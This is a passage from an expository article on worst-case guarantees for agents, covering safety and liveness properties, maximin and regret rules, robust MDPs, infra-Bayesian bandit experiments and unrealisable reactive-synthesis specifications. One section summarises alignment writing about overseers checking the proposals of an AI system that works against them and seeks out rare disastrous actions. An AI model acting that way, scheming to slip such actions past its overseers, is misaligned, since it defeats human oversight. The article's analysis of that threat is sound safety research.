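# When Worst-Case Assumptions About the Environment Make Safe Agents Useless or Overcautious

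## What a guarantee against every environment says

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a program or machine will meet a stated requirement whatever its environment does. Computer scientists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers look for such proofs because tests cover only some of the situations a system can face in use. For example, programs that run side by side can interleave their steps in so many orders that exhaustive testing is impossible, as Lamport observed in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977).

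The standard method is to treat everything outside the system as an opponent that always makes the most damaging move. A design that withstands this opponent also withstands anything milder, so one proof covers every case. But there may be no such design, or the only one may be a machine that hardly acts. In other cases a design works, but its precautions sacrifice much of the performance that people wanted from it, a loss engineers call conservatism.

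### Agents, environments and specifications

The agent is the system being designed, and its environment is everything outside its control that affects the outcome, including weather, hardware faults, other software and other people. A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history of events. Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015) define it in *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* as a function from histories to moves. A single strategy can therefore include any amount of looking, waiting and changing course. A specification is a precise statement of what the agent must achieve or avoid. Formally, it is the set of all state sequences the designer would accept.

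Lamport distinguished two kinds of property that a designer has to prove. A safety property states that something will not happen, for instance that a delivery robot never hits a pedestrian. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that the parcel eventually arrives. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact:

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy P.
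- P is a liveness property if every finite stretch, whatever it contains, has some continuation that satisfies P.

Under the safety definition, a collision is irremediable because nothing that happens later can undo it. A late parcel may still arrive tomorrow, so no finite record can show that the liveness property is false. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

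A safety property alone can never require that something eventually happens. Butler Lampson writes in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), his guide for system builders, that "code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec". There are two exceptions. First, a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. If a parcel must arrive within an hour, a robot that never leaves the depot violates the specification once the hour has passed. Second, doing nothing doesn't help when the specification restricts the environment as well as the agent. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper point out in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* that a safety specification is impossible to meet exactly when the environment can cause the bad event by itself. For example, no robot can guarantee that "nothing ever touches the robot", because a cyclist can ride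 into it while it is parked.

### One strategy for all environments

Write E for the set of environments that the designer admits and φ for the specification. A worst-case guarantee has the form

∃s ∀e ∈ E: the run of s in e satisfies φ.

In words, there is a strategy s such that the specification φ holds for every environment e in E. Researchers in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, call such an s a winning strategy and call φ realisable if one exists. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) uses both terms this way. The guarantee depends on which environments E contains. In *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023), where tasks are written in a temporal logic for finite runs, the designer states which environment strategies count, and the agent must succeed against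 all of them. Without such a statement, every environment strategy counts, and the agent faces an unrestricted adversary.

Swapping the quantifiers gives a weaker claim, ∀e ∃s, which means that for each environment, some strategy succeeds. This is useful only to a designer who knows which environment the agent will meet. The claim ∃s ∃e is weaker still, and means that some strategy succeeds in at least one environment. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) calls such a strategy a "cooperative solution" and one that succeeds in every environment a "strong solution".

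Abadi and colleagues worked out when the order of the quantifiers makes a difference. They call a specification weakly realisable if, for each deterministic environment, an implementer who knows exactly how that environment will behave can satisfy it. For practically any specification that a designer would write down, this is no easier than satisfying it with one program in an unpredictable environment. (The specification must be a Borel set, as almost every specification expressible in temporal logic is.) The argument treats the specification as an infinite game between the agent and the environment, in which both see every move. By a theorem of the logician Donald Martin, one of them must have a winning strategy. If the agent has none, the environment has one, and an environment that follows it defeats the agent even when the agent knows the strategy in advance.

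Where the order does matter, something is usually hidden from the agent. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give a small example. An agent at a fork has two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1, the other to a bad state with reward 0, and the agent always returns from either state to the fork. Which action is good never changes, but the agent does not know it at the start. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. An agent that knew its environment would collect γ/(1 − γ²) in total. An agent without memory must apply the same rule at every visit, and in the worst case it can do no better than toss a coin each time, which yields half of that. An agent with memory can toss the coin once, see which state it reaches, and then either repeat that action or switch permanently. It falls short of the informed agent by only γ/2.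 With γ = 0.9, the three totals are about 4.74, 2.37 and 4.29. In this example, most of the apparent loss from planning for the worst case came from the agent's lack of memory.

### Opponents and known probabilities

The formula above contains no probabilities. *Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) compares two classical models of the environment. In a two-player zero-sum game, the environment has the opposite goal to the agent's, and the designer looks for a strategy that ensures a minimum performance against every strategy of the opponent. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the environment moves according to known probabilities. An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later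 rewards discounted. An MDP is a game in which the opponent has already committed to a possibly randomised strategy that the designer knows.

In one example, a commuter must reach work within an hour. The car has the best average, 33 minutes, but heavy traffic can make the trip take more than an hour. The bicycle always meets the limit and averages 45 minutes. A better plan is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This never takes more than 59 minutes and averages about 37.6. A commuter who looked only at averages would take the car and sometimes arrive late. The one-hour limit alone gives no reason to prefer the train plan to the bicycle, since both meet it.

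The robust MDP lies between the game and the MDP. The designer knows only that the transition probabilities P belong to an uncertainty set 𝒫, and looks for the policy π that maximises the minimum expected return R(π, P) over all P in 𝒫. Using the minimum is a modelling decision. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that one can equally treat whatever selects P as an ally or as random, and that the random case reduces to an ordinary MDP. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative.

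Synthesis and control also fit this scheme, as Pnueli set out in *Synthesis of Designs* (2006). In synthesis, s is a program and e is a sequence of inputs. In control, s is a controller and e is a sequence of disturbances to a physical plant. In both, φ is correct behaviour under all "appropriately constrained" environments. In robust reinforcement learning, s is a policy, e is a choice of transition probabilities from the uncertainty set, and φ is a lower bound on the expected return.

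### A delivery robot with three strategies

Suppose a delivery robot must commit to a choice before it leaves the depot, without knowing whether the streets are clear, busy or hostile. Hostile means that someone on the way is trying to trap or wreck the robot. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| Strategy | Clear | Busy | Hostile | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
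| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Slow route | 6 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Fast route | 10 | 5 | −20 | −20 | 20 |

Let u(s, e) be the payoff of strategy s in environment e. Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best:

maxₛ minₑ u(s, e).

The worst payoffs are 0, −1 and −20, so a designer who follows maximin keeps the robot in the depot. The choice would be the same if the 6 and the 4 in the slow route's row were 6,000 and 4,000. People have long disputed whether this is a defect of the rule or its purpose.

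Regret measures each payoff against the best that any strategy could have obtained in the same environment:

r(s, e) = maxₜ u(t, e) − u(s, e),

where t runs over all the strategies. The column maxima are 10, 5 and 0. Subtracting each row from them gives regrets of 10, 5 and 0 for staying, 4, 1 and 1 for the slow route, and 0, 0 and 20 for the fast route. Minimax regret, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) attribute to the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the row whose largest regret is smallest, minₛ maxₑ r(s, e). That is the slow route, with 4. The comparison of such rules on a common footing goes back at least to Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, an axiomatic study of the various criteria.

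A designer who maximizes expected value assigns a probability p(e) to each environment and picks the strategy with the largest Σₑ p(e) u(s, e). Suppose the hostile environment has probability q, and the clear and busy ones share the rest equally. Staying is then worth 0, the slow route 5 − 6q and the fast route 7.5 − 27.5q. The fast route is best when q is below about 0.12, the slow route is best from there up to 5/6 (about 0.83), and staying is best above that. The maximin designer therefore acts like someone who thinks a hostile street is far more likely than not, although maximin doesn't involve estimating q.

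The same table shows why the order of the quantifiers matters. For each environment, some strategy earns the column maximum (fast, fast, stay), but no single strategy earns all three. If the robot could inspect the street before committing, "look, then choose" would be a single strategy that earns 10, 5 or 0, depending on the environment.

If we delete the hostile column and keep every other number the same, the worst payoffs become 0 for staying, 4 for the slow route and 5 for the fast route. Maximin now selects the fast route, which it ranked last when the hostile column was included. This reversal comes entirely from the designer's decision about which environments to admit.

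### Four ways to be disappointed

A worst-case guarantee can disappoint its designer in four ways: no strategy achieves it, the agent achieves it by doing nothing useful, the agent gives up much of its performance to achieve it, or it holds only in the environments the designer chose to consider.

If the designer of the delivery robot demands a positive payoff on every street, none of the three strategies will do, because none earns anything on a hostile street. A specification that no strategy can meet is called unrealisable. Abadi and colleagues give an example from computing, the harmless-looking requirement that a register eventually holds the value 1. It is unrealisable if the environment may act without pause, because the system then never gets a turn to set the register. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) reports that initial specifications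 are often unrealisable, commonly because the assumptions about the environment are incomplete.

A robot that stays parked in the depot satisfies the guarantee "never lose anything", but only vacuously, and it is of no use. Useful and useless behaviour can also score the same in the worst case. Abate and colleagues construct a robust MDP with two states, of which only the second gives a reward. In the first state the agent has two actions, and one is always twice as likely as the other to reach the second state, but the exact probability is uncertain and may be zero. If it is zero, neither action reaches the second state, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero. Every policy is therefore optimal by the maximin standard, including one that always takes the inferior action.

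Whether a guarantee sacrifices too much performance is a matter of degree. Suppose the designer will accept a loss of at most 1. The slow route meets this limit and still delivers parcels, but it scores 4 units less than the fast route on a clear street and 1 less on a busy one. That sacrifice is worthwhile if hostile streets are common, but it gains nothing if nobody has ever attacked a delivery robot in that town. Brenguier and colleagues call the fully antagonistic environment a "bold abstraction" of reality because most environments have goals other than making the agent fail. They grant that the abstraction is simple and sound, since a strategy that succeeds against an antagonist also succeeds against an environment with other goals. But they object that the resulting strategies may be overcautious, or that the search may find none where a less hostile and more accurate model would allow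 one.

Narrowing the set of environments eases all three of these problems and creates the fourth. Without the hostile column, the fast route provably yields at least 5, but that proof doesn't protect a robot that meets a hostile street and loses 20. Software with machine-checked proofs has failed in the same way. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the thin layer of code that connects the protocol to the operating system, and they arose because assumptions behind the proofs were false.

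## Whether it is rational to plan for the worst case

Maximin comes from the theory of games, where the opponent is a person with opposed interests. John von Neumann proved the central theorem in 1928. As an example, suppose a guard can watch one of two gates and a thief tries one of them. The thief takes goods worth 4 from an unwatched north gate, goods worth 1 from an unwatched south gate, and nothing if the guard is there. A guard who always watches the north gate can lose 1, and a guard who always watches the south gate can lose 4. It is better to choose at random and watch the north gate four times in five, because the expected loss is then 0.8 whichever gate the thief tries. The thief can secure the same 0.8 by trying the north gate one time in five. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has such a pair of plans:

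maxₓ minᵧ xᵀAy = minᵧ maxₓ xᵀAy.

Here A is the table of the first player's payoffs, and x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves. The guard's plan is not too pessimistic, because a competent thief will make the guard lose 0.8, and no other plan does better against that thief.

### Nature as an opponent

The statistician Abraham Wald applied the rule to problems that have no opponent. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes this as treating nature as the opposing player. A statistician estimating an unknown quantity treats its true value as nature's move, and Wald proved that the minimax theorem holds for a broad class of such problems, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game*.

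The mathematics still applies when nature replaces the opponent, but the original justification doesn't, because a storm, unlike a thief, has no reason to mix the two gates in the most damaging proportion. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a different justification from Wald's 1950 book. Wald thought a minimax solution was generally reasonable when no prior probability distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it.

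Other theorists accepted that starting point and proposed different rules. One is Savage's minimax regret, which selected the slow route for the delivery robot. TU Delft's lecturers think it suits elected officials who may have to justify a decision afterwards. An awkward property of the rule is that adding an option the chooser rejects can reverse the order of the other two. Suppose option A yields 6 in one state of the world and 3 in another, while option B yields 4 and 6. Their largest regrets are 3 and 2, so the rule selects B. If we add option C, which yields 9 and 0, the largest regrets become 3 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, and the rule selects A.

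The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that the chooser fix a weight α between 0 and 1 and score each option by

α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff).

With α = 0 this is maximin. Hurwicz also proved a more general theorem, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents in simplified form. The theorem assumes that preferences are transitive, that an option at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, and that only the payoffs matter, not which state yields which. It also assumes that merging two states doesn't change how two options compare if each option has the same payoff in both states. Under these conditions, only an option's best and worst payoffs can affect its rank.

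The proof compares two options across three states, one with payoffs (0, 0, 10) and the other with payoffs (10, 10, 0). Merging the first two states leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0), which differ only in the order of the payoffs, so the chooser must be indifferent. Reordering (10, 10, 0) gives (0, 10, 10), so the chooser is also indifferent between (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10). Any option (0, x, 10) with x between 0 and 10 lies between these two, so it must have the same rank.

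This result is uncomfortable because (0, 10, 10) is better than (0, 0, 10) in one state and worse in none. A chooser who prefers (0, 10, 10) has to give up one of the conditions. The usual solution is to assign every state the same probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls the principle of insufficient reason. But the probabilities then depend on how the chooser lists the states. A plane crash has probability 1/2 if the only alternative is "no crash", and 1/3 if the chooser lists landing on time and landing late separately.

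### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) writes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin and related rules were the prevailing answer to uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, after which theorists came to see that these rules often recommend unacceptable decisions. In his best-known example, a person in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, while the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so a follower of maximin must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. A follower of maximin could also never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

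Savage's and Hurwicz's rules do little better here. Suppose the poor job is worth 10, the good job 100 and death −1,000,000. The largest regret is 90 for staying and 1,000,010 for flying, so minimax regret also recommends staying in New York. Hurwicz's rule recommends the flight only if α, the weight on the best outcome, exceeds about 0.9999. Unlike these three rules, maximising expected utility takes into account the probability of a crash, and it recommends the flight whenever that probability is below about 1 in 11,000, which it is on any ordinary flight.

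Harsanyi called this a failure of continuity, because an unlikely event should not continue to determine behaviour entirely as its probability approaches zero. He also denied that people can avoid using probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose a person can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and one that pays $100 if that candidate loses. It would be foolish to refuse both, and choosing either implies a probability of at least one half for that event. Similarly, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of one or nearly one.

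His target was the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, compares the principles they would adopt with those a person would choose for a society "in which his enemy is to assign him his place". He did not recommend maximin for everyday decisions. It is suitable, on his account, when three conditions hold:

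- The chooser has no basis, or only a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
- The maximin option is acceptable, and the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more than it secures.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

He later gave the first condition a minor role and rested his case on the other two.

The Chicago job meets only the third condition, because airlines have accident statistics and the person very much wants a better job. The example therefore refutes maximin as a universal rule, but not the restricted rule that Rawls defended. Harsanyi's reply to the restricted rule was that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when maximising expected utility would lead to decisions as good or almost as good. The second and third conditions support him, because both are about how much the outcomes matter. If the safe option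 is worth 100 and the risky one either 101 or −1,000, maximising expected utility also favours the safe option unless the probability of the bad outcome is below about 1 in 1,100. The remaining dispute is therefore whether a chooser can always supply the probabilities.

The argument about justice is partly separate from the one about rational choice. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and defended the standard with reasons that did not depend on the rule. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) traces the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than to a mistake by either side about decision theory.

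### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 if the ball is one of that bet's colours.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
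|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. Together they violate Savage's "sure-thing principle", under which the choice between two options should not depend on a state where both pay the same. Yellow pays nothing in both I and II, and $100 in both III and IV, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

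The older rules don't explain the pattern either. All four bets have a best payoff of $100 and a worst of $0, so someone following maximin or Hurwicz's rule would be indifferent among them. Comparing regrets doesn't separate the bets within each pair. Ellsberg attributed the choices to the ambiguity of the information, meaning how scanty, unreliable or conflicting it is. He gathered his evidence informally by asking people what they would do, and the economists he asked disagreed. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him, violated the axioms and still wanted to after thinking it over.

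Gilboa and Schmeidler turned the pattern into a decision rule, in a working paper that appeared as a journal article in 1989. The chooser considers a set C of probability distributions and ranks each option f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

In Ellsberg's urn, C contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. The last column of the table then ranks I above II and IV above III, which matches most people's choices. The rule is ordinary expected utility when C contains a single distribution and Wald's maximin when C contains every distribution. The robust MDP described earlier applies the same rule to transition probabilities.

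Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of the axioms are standard, but two differ from Savage's theory. One requires that mixing two options with the same third option leave their ranking unchanged, but only when the third option has a constant payoff. The other, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good options be no worse than either. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. A person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. This protects against an unfavourable urn, and the axiom allows the person to prefer it to betting on a fixed colour.

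This rule also avoids the absurd result in the Chicago example. If the person is sure only that the probability of a crash lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million, the lowest expected utility of flying is about 99, against 10 for staying. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper on the same model, calls the preference for flying "objectively rational" because flying is better under every distribution in the set. It calls a preference based on the minimum alone "subjectively rational". The preference for red over black in Ellsberg's urn is only subjectively rational, because black is the better bet if the urn holds more than 30 black balls.

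The theorem recovers the set C from preferences that a person already has. A designer who wants to know what an agent should prefer must still decide which distributions to include in C, and a very wide set makes the agent as conservative as maximin would.

### When the worst case deserves the weight

Planning for the worst case is most justified when someone is searching for the weak point. If one input in a million makes a program fail, a user who types at random will almost never find it, but an attacker who can try inputs quickly may find it within the hour. In the 2021 post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris applies this to a team that checks the proposals of an AI system working against them. The team is in danger even if only a small share of possible actions would be disastrous, because the system is selecting for those. Dismissing the danger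 would require showing that nobody is searching, that no disastrous action exists, or that disastrous actions are too hard for the adversary to find.

A person who maximises expected utility can also plan for the worst case if an opponent sees the strategy first and then makes the most damaging reply. Each strategy's expected payoff is then its worst payoff, so maximising expected utility and planning for the worst case lead to the same choice. The two approaches differ again if the opponent has limited skill or may not exist.

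Shlegeris warns against confusing the case of an adversary with one where bad outcomes are merely common. Training, for example, may produce an AI model with goals its developers did not intend, but it isn't aimed at producing such a model. If half the models that training could find were safe, there would be an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk therefore depends on how common bad models are, whereas against an adversary it depends on whether any exist within reach.

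Another reason to plan for the worst case is that one solution then covers every milder case. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know that usually nobody does. Used this way, the worst-case assumption is a research method, and a researcher should drop it if it makes the problem impossible. Shlegeris also mentions efforts to guard against many individually unlikely failures. Such work can be justified without maximin, since a hundred independent failures with a probability of 1 percent each have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Mary Phuong, whom the post thanks for suggestions, separates the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do. A safety engineer can consistently concentrate on those cases without believing that things will go badly.

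An environment can react to an agent without being hostile. Other drivers, for example, may learn how a self-driving car behaves and adjust to it. The designer then has to evaluate a whole strategy along with the reactions it provokes, but those reactions may be helpful. Worst-case planning is justified only if the designer can't predict the reactions and some would be very harmful.

Irreversible losses weaken a different argument for judging policies by their average payoff, which is that good and bad luck tend to cancel over many repetitions, so a policy with a high expected payoff usually earns a high actual payoff. A loss that ends the series leaves no later rounds in which luck could cancel. Still, a designer can account for this by giving the loss a very large negative utility, and the example of the flight to Chicago shows that even a risk of death can be worth taking if its probability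 is small enough. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to count the whole loss, including all the future value it eliminates. It justifies ignoring the loss's probability only when nobody can defend an estimate of it, which was also Wald's condition.

### Infra-Bayesian agents and the trapped arm

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to build this kind of caution into a learning agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it on evidence. Its best guarantees depend on the true environment, or something close enough, being among those it considers. An infra-Bayesian agent can assign ordinary probabilities to some questions and leave others open. It then picks the policy with the highest expected value under the least favourable of the remaining possibilities, much as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's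 rule.

Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to learn without abandoning earlier plans. Ellsberg's urn shows why this is difficult. Before the draw, the cautious person prefers bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow). If the person then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1. The person now wants to switch to bet III, although yellow would have paid the same under both bets. To prevent this, an infra-Bayesian agent stores each hypothesis as a scaled probability distribution λμ plus a constant b, and values a payoff function f at λE_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds to b what those outcomes would have contributed to the value, instead of discarding it. Here the contribution from yellow stays in the sum, so the lowest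 values remain 2/3 for bet IV and 1/3 for bet III, and the person has no reason to switch.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers, called arms, each with its own chance of a reward. In one test, the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, but Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second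 arm.

In the main experiment, the agent chose between two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better arm also had a small chance of setting off a trap, with a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether the world was safe or risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that it was risky. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true. Regret is measured against a policy that knows the true world, and the catastrophe rate is the share of runs in which the trap went off.

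| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
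| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the greedy Bayesian matched the infra-Bayesian agent on every measure when its prior was correct, and the large gap appeared only when its prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far worse. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret. On that reading, the agent's regret of 39.6 means it pulled the worse arm 99 times and the better arm once. It had no way to correct itself, because only pulls of the better arm could show whether that arm was trapped. The Bayesian's median regret of 0.4 doesn't reflect the catastrophes it suffered in 1.5 percent of runs. At 1,000 each, these added about 15 to its average regret per run, which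 is still well below 39.6.

If the medians represent typical losses, then once more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky, the cautious agent is a better choice than a Bayesian agent that starts with a 1 percent probability of risk. But a less confident prior would also have avoided most of the loss. The regret figures imply a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull in a risky world, or an average loss of 10 per pull. A greedy Bayesian agent that has identified the better arm avoids it once it puts the probability of a risky world above 4 percent, because at 4 percent the arm's expected payoff falls to 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. An agent that started at 50 percent would have been cautious without a maximin rule, but the experiment did not include such an agent.

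The problem was also very small, with two arms, two possible sets of reward probabilities and two kinds of world. The results show that maximin can protect an agent from a confident and mistaken prior, but can considerably reduce its reward where the danger is rare. Because both agents had the trap among their hypotheses from the start, the experiment did not test the situation that motivated infra-Bayesianism, in which the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses.

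## Reactive synthesis when no strategy can win

A reactive synthesis tool takes a specification and either returns a program that provably meets it in every environment or reports that no such program exists. The tool can report failure even for tasks that people find easy, because a single conceivable environment can defeat every program. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards under which a tool still returns something useful.

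### From a formula to a game

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner formalised the problem in 1989. The designer writes the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Gφ means φ holds at every step, Fφ means φ holds at some step, and φ U ψ means φ holds until ψ does. A delivery robot's task might be G ¬crash ∧ F delivered, which means "never crash, and eventually deliver". The designer also divides the variables into inputs, which the environment sets at each step, and outputs, which the agent sets.

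*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe et al., 2026) describes the standard algorithm for LTLf, the version of the logic for tasks that end. The algorithm translates the formula into a finite automaton whose states record everything about the past that can still affect whether the formula is satisfied. The agent and the environment then play a game on this automaton. At each step the agent picks the outputs and the environment picks the inputs, and together these determine the next state. The agent wins if it reaches a goal state, in which the task is complete.

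To find out whether the agent can force this, the algorithm works backwards from the goal:

Win₀ = the set of goal states

Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ {q : ∃Y ∀X δ(q, X, Y) ∈ Winᵢ}.

Here δ(q, X, Y) is the state that follows q when the environment picks X and the agent picks Y. Each round adds the states from which some agent move leads into the set whatever the environment does. When a round adds nothing, the process stops and the set is the winning region. If the starting state is in this region, the agent wins by always making the move that brought its current state into the set, because each move takes it at least one round closer to the goal. Otherwise the specification is unrealisable.

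Suppose a robot in a lobby must reach a mailroom, and a corridor that nobody can block connects the two. Win₀ contains only the mailroom. The first round adds the corridor, because the robot can drive from there to the mailroom whatever anyone does. The second round adds the lobby, and the third adds nothing. The lobby is in the winning region, so the tool returns the strategy "enter the corridor, then drive to the mailroom".

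Solving the game takes time proportional to the size of the automaton, but the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ exceeds 4 billion at n = 5. The problem is complete for the class 2EXPTIME, so every algorithm takes doubly exponential time on some inputs. Such growth is rare in practice, according to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025).

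### A door that a person may keep shut

This example replaces the corridor with a door. At each step, a person holds the door open or shut, and the robot waits or drives forward without knowing which the person will do. The next state is as follows.

| Robot's move in the lobby | Door open | Door shut |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Lobby | Lobby |
| Drive forward | Mailroom | Lobby |

The lobby can join the winning region only if one row of the table leads to the mailroom in both columns. Neither row does, so the first round adds nothing and the winning region stays as just the mailroom. The tool reports "unrealisable" and returns no strategy, not even "drive forward". The calculation does not account for the fact that almost anyone who saw a robot waiting there would open the door.

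*Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, by Raman and Kress-Gazit, separates unrealisable tasks, which the environment can prevent, from the more serious case of unsatisfiable tasks, which fail whatever the environment does. A robot told to patrol rooms that no passage connects has an unsatisfiable task. If the rooms are connected but someone could close a door between them, the task is only unrealisable.

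To help designers see what went wrong, Raman and Kress-Gazit built a game in which the user moves the robot and the computer plays a counterstrategy, an environment strategy that defeats every possible robot strategy. In one example, the robot starts on the deck of a house and must visit the porch repeatedly. It can get there through the kitchen, which is next to the deck, or through the bedroom and then the living room. It may not enter the kitchen while it senses a person or the living room while it senses a fire, and it never senses both at once. The counterstrategy produces a person whenever the robot is on the deck and a fire whenever it is in the bedroom, so the robot goes back and forth between the deck and the bedroom forever. A designer who sees this can judge how much the failure matters, given that it requires fires to start and go out in time with the robot's movements.

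Raju, Ehlers and Topcu (2021), in *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory*, describe a similar case in which a robot shares a workspace with a human. The robot must keep out of the human's way and, when necessary, recharge by staying at a charging station for two steps in a row. The specification is unrealisable because the human can always move into the robot's lane and force it to back out. Raju and colleagues accept this result, but they point out that an engineer would still write a controller by hand that recharges the robot whenever the human at least occasionally stays clear.

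*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) describes a program that sends a packet marked 0 until it is acknowledged, then a packet marked 1 until it is acknowledged, and so on forever. The specification is unrealisable because the network could lose every packet from some point on, yet the implementation seems obvious.

A designer could instead drop the requirement to reach the mailroom, which no strategy can guarantee, and ask only that the robot never hit the door. For a safety specification like this, the algorithm finds the states from which the environment can force a violation and keeps the robot out of them. Doing nothing satisfies this specification, as it does most safety specifications, so the tool may return a strategy that never moves the robot. One remedy is to add the assumption that the person will eventually open the door, but this has its own difficulties. The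 alternative is to keep the original specification and ask for a strategy that does as well as it can.

### Strategies that keep trying

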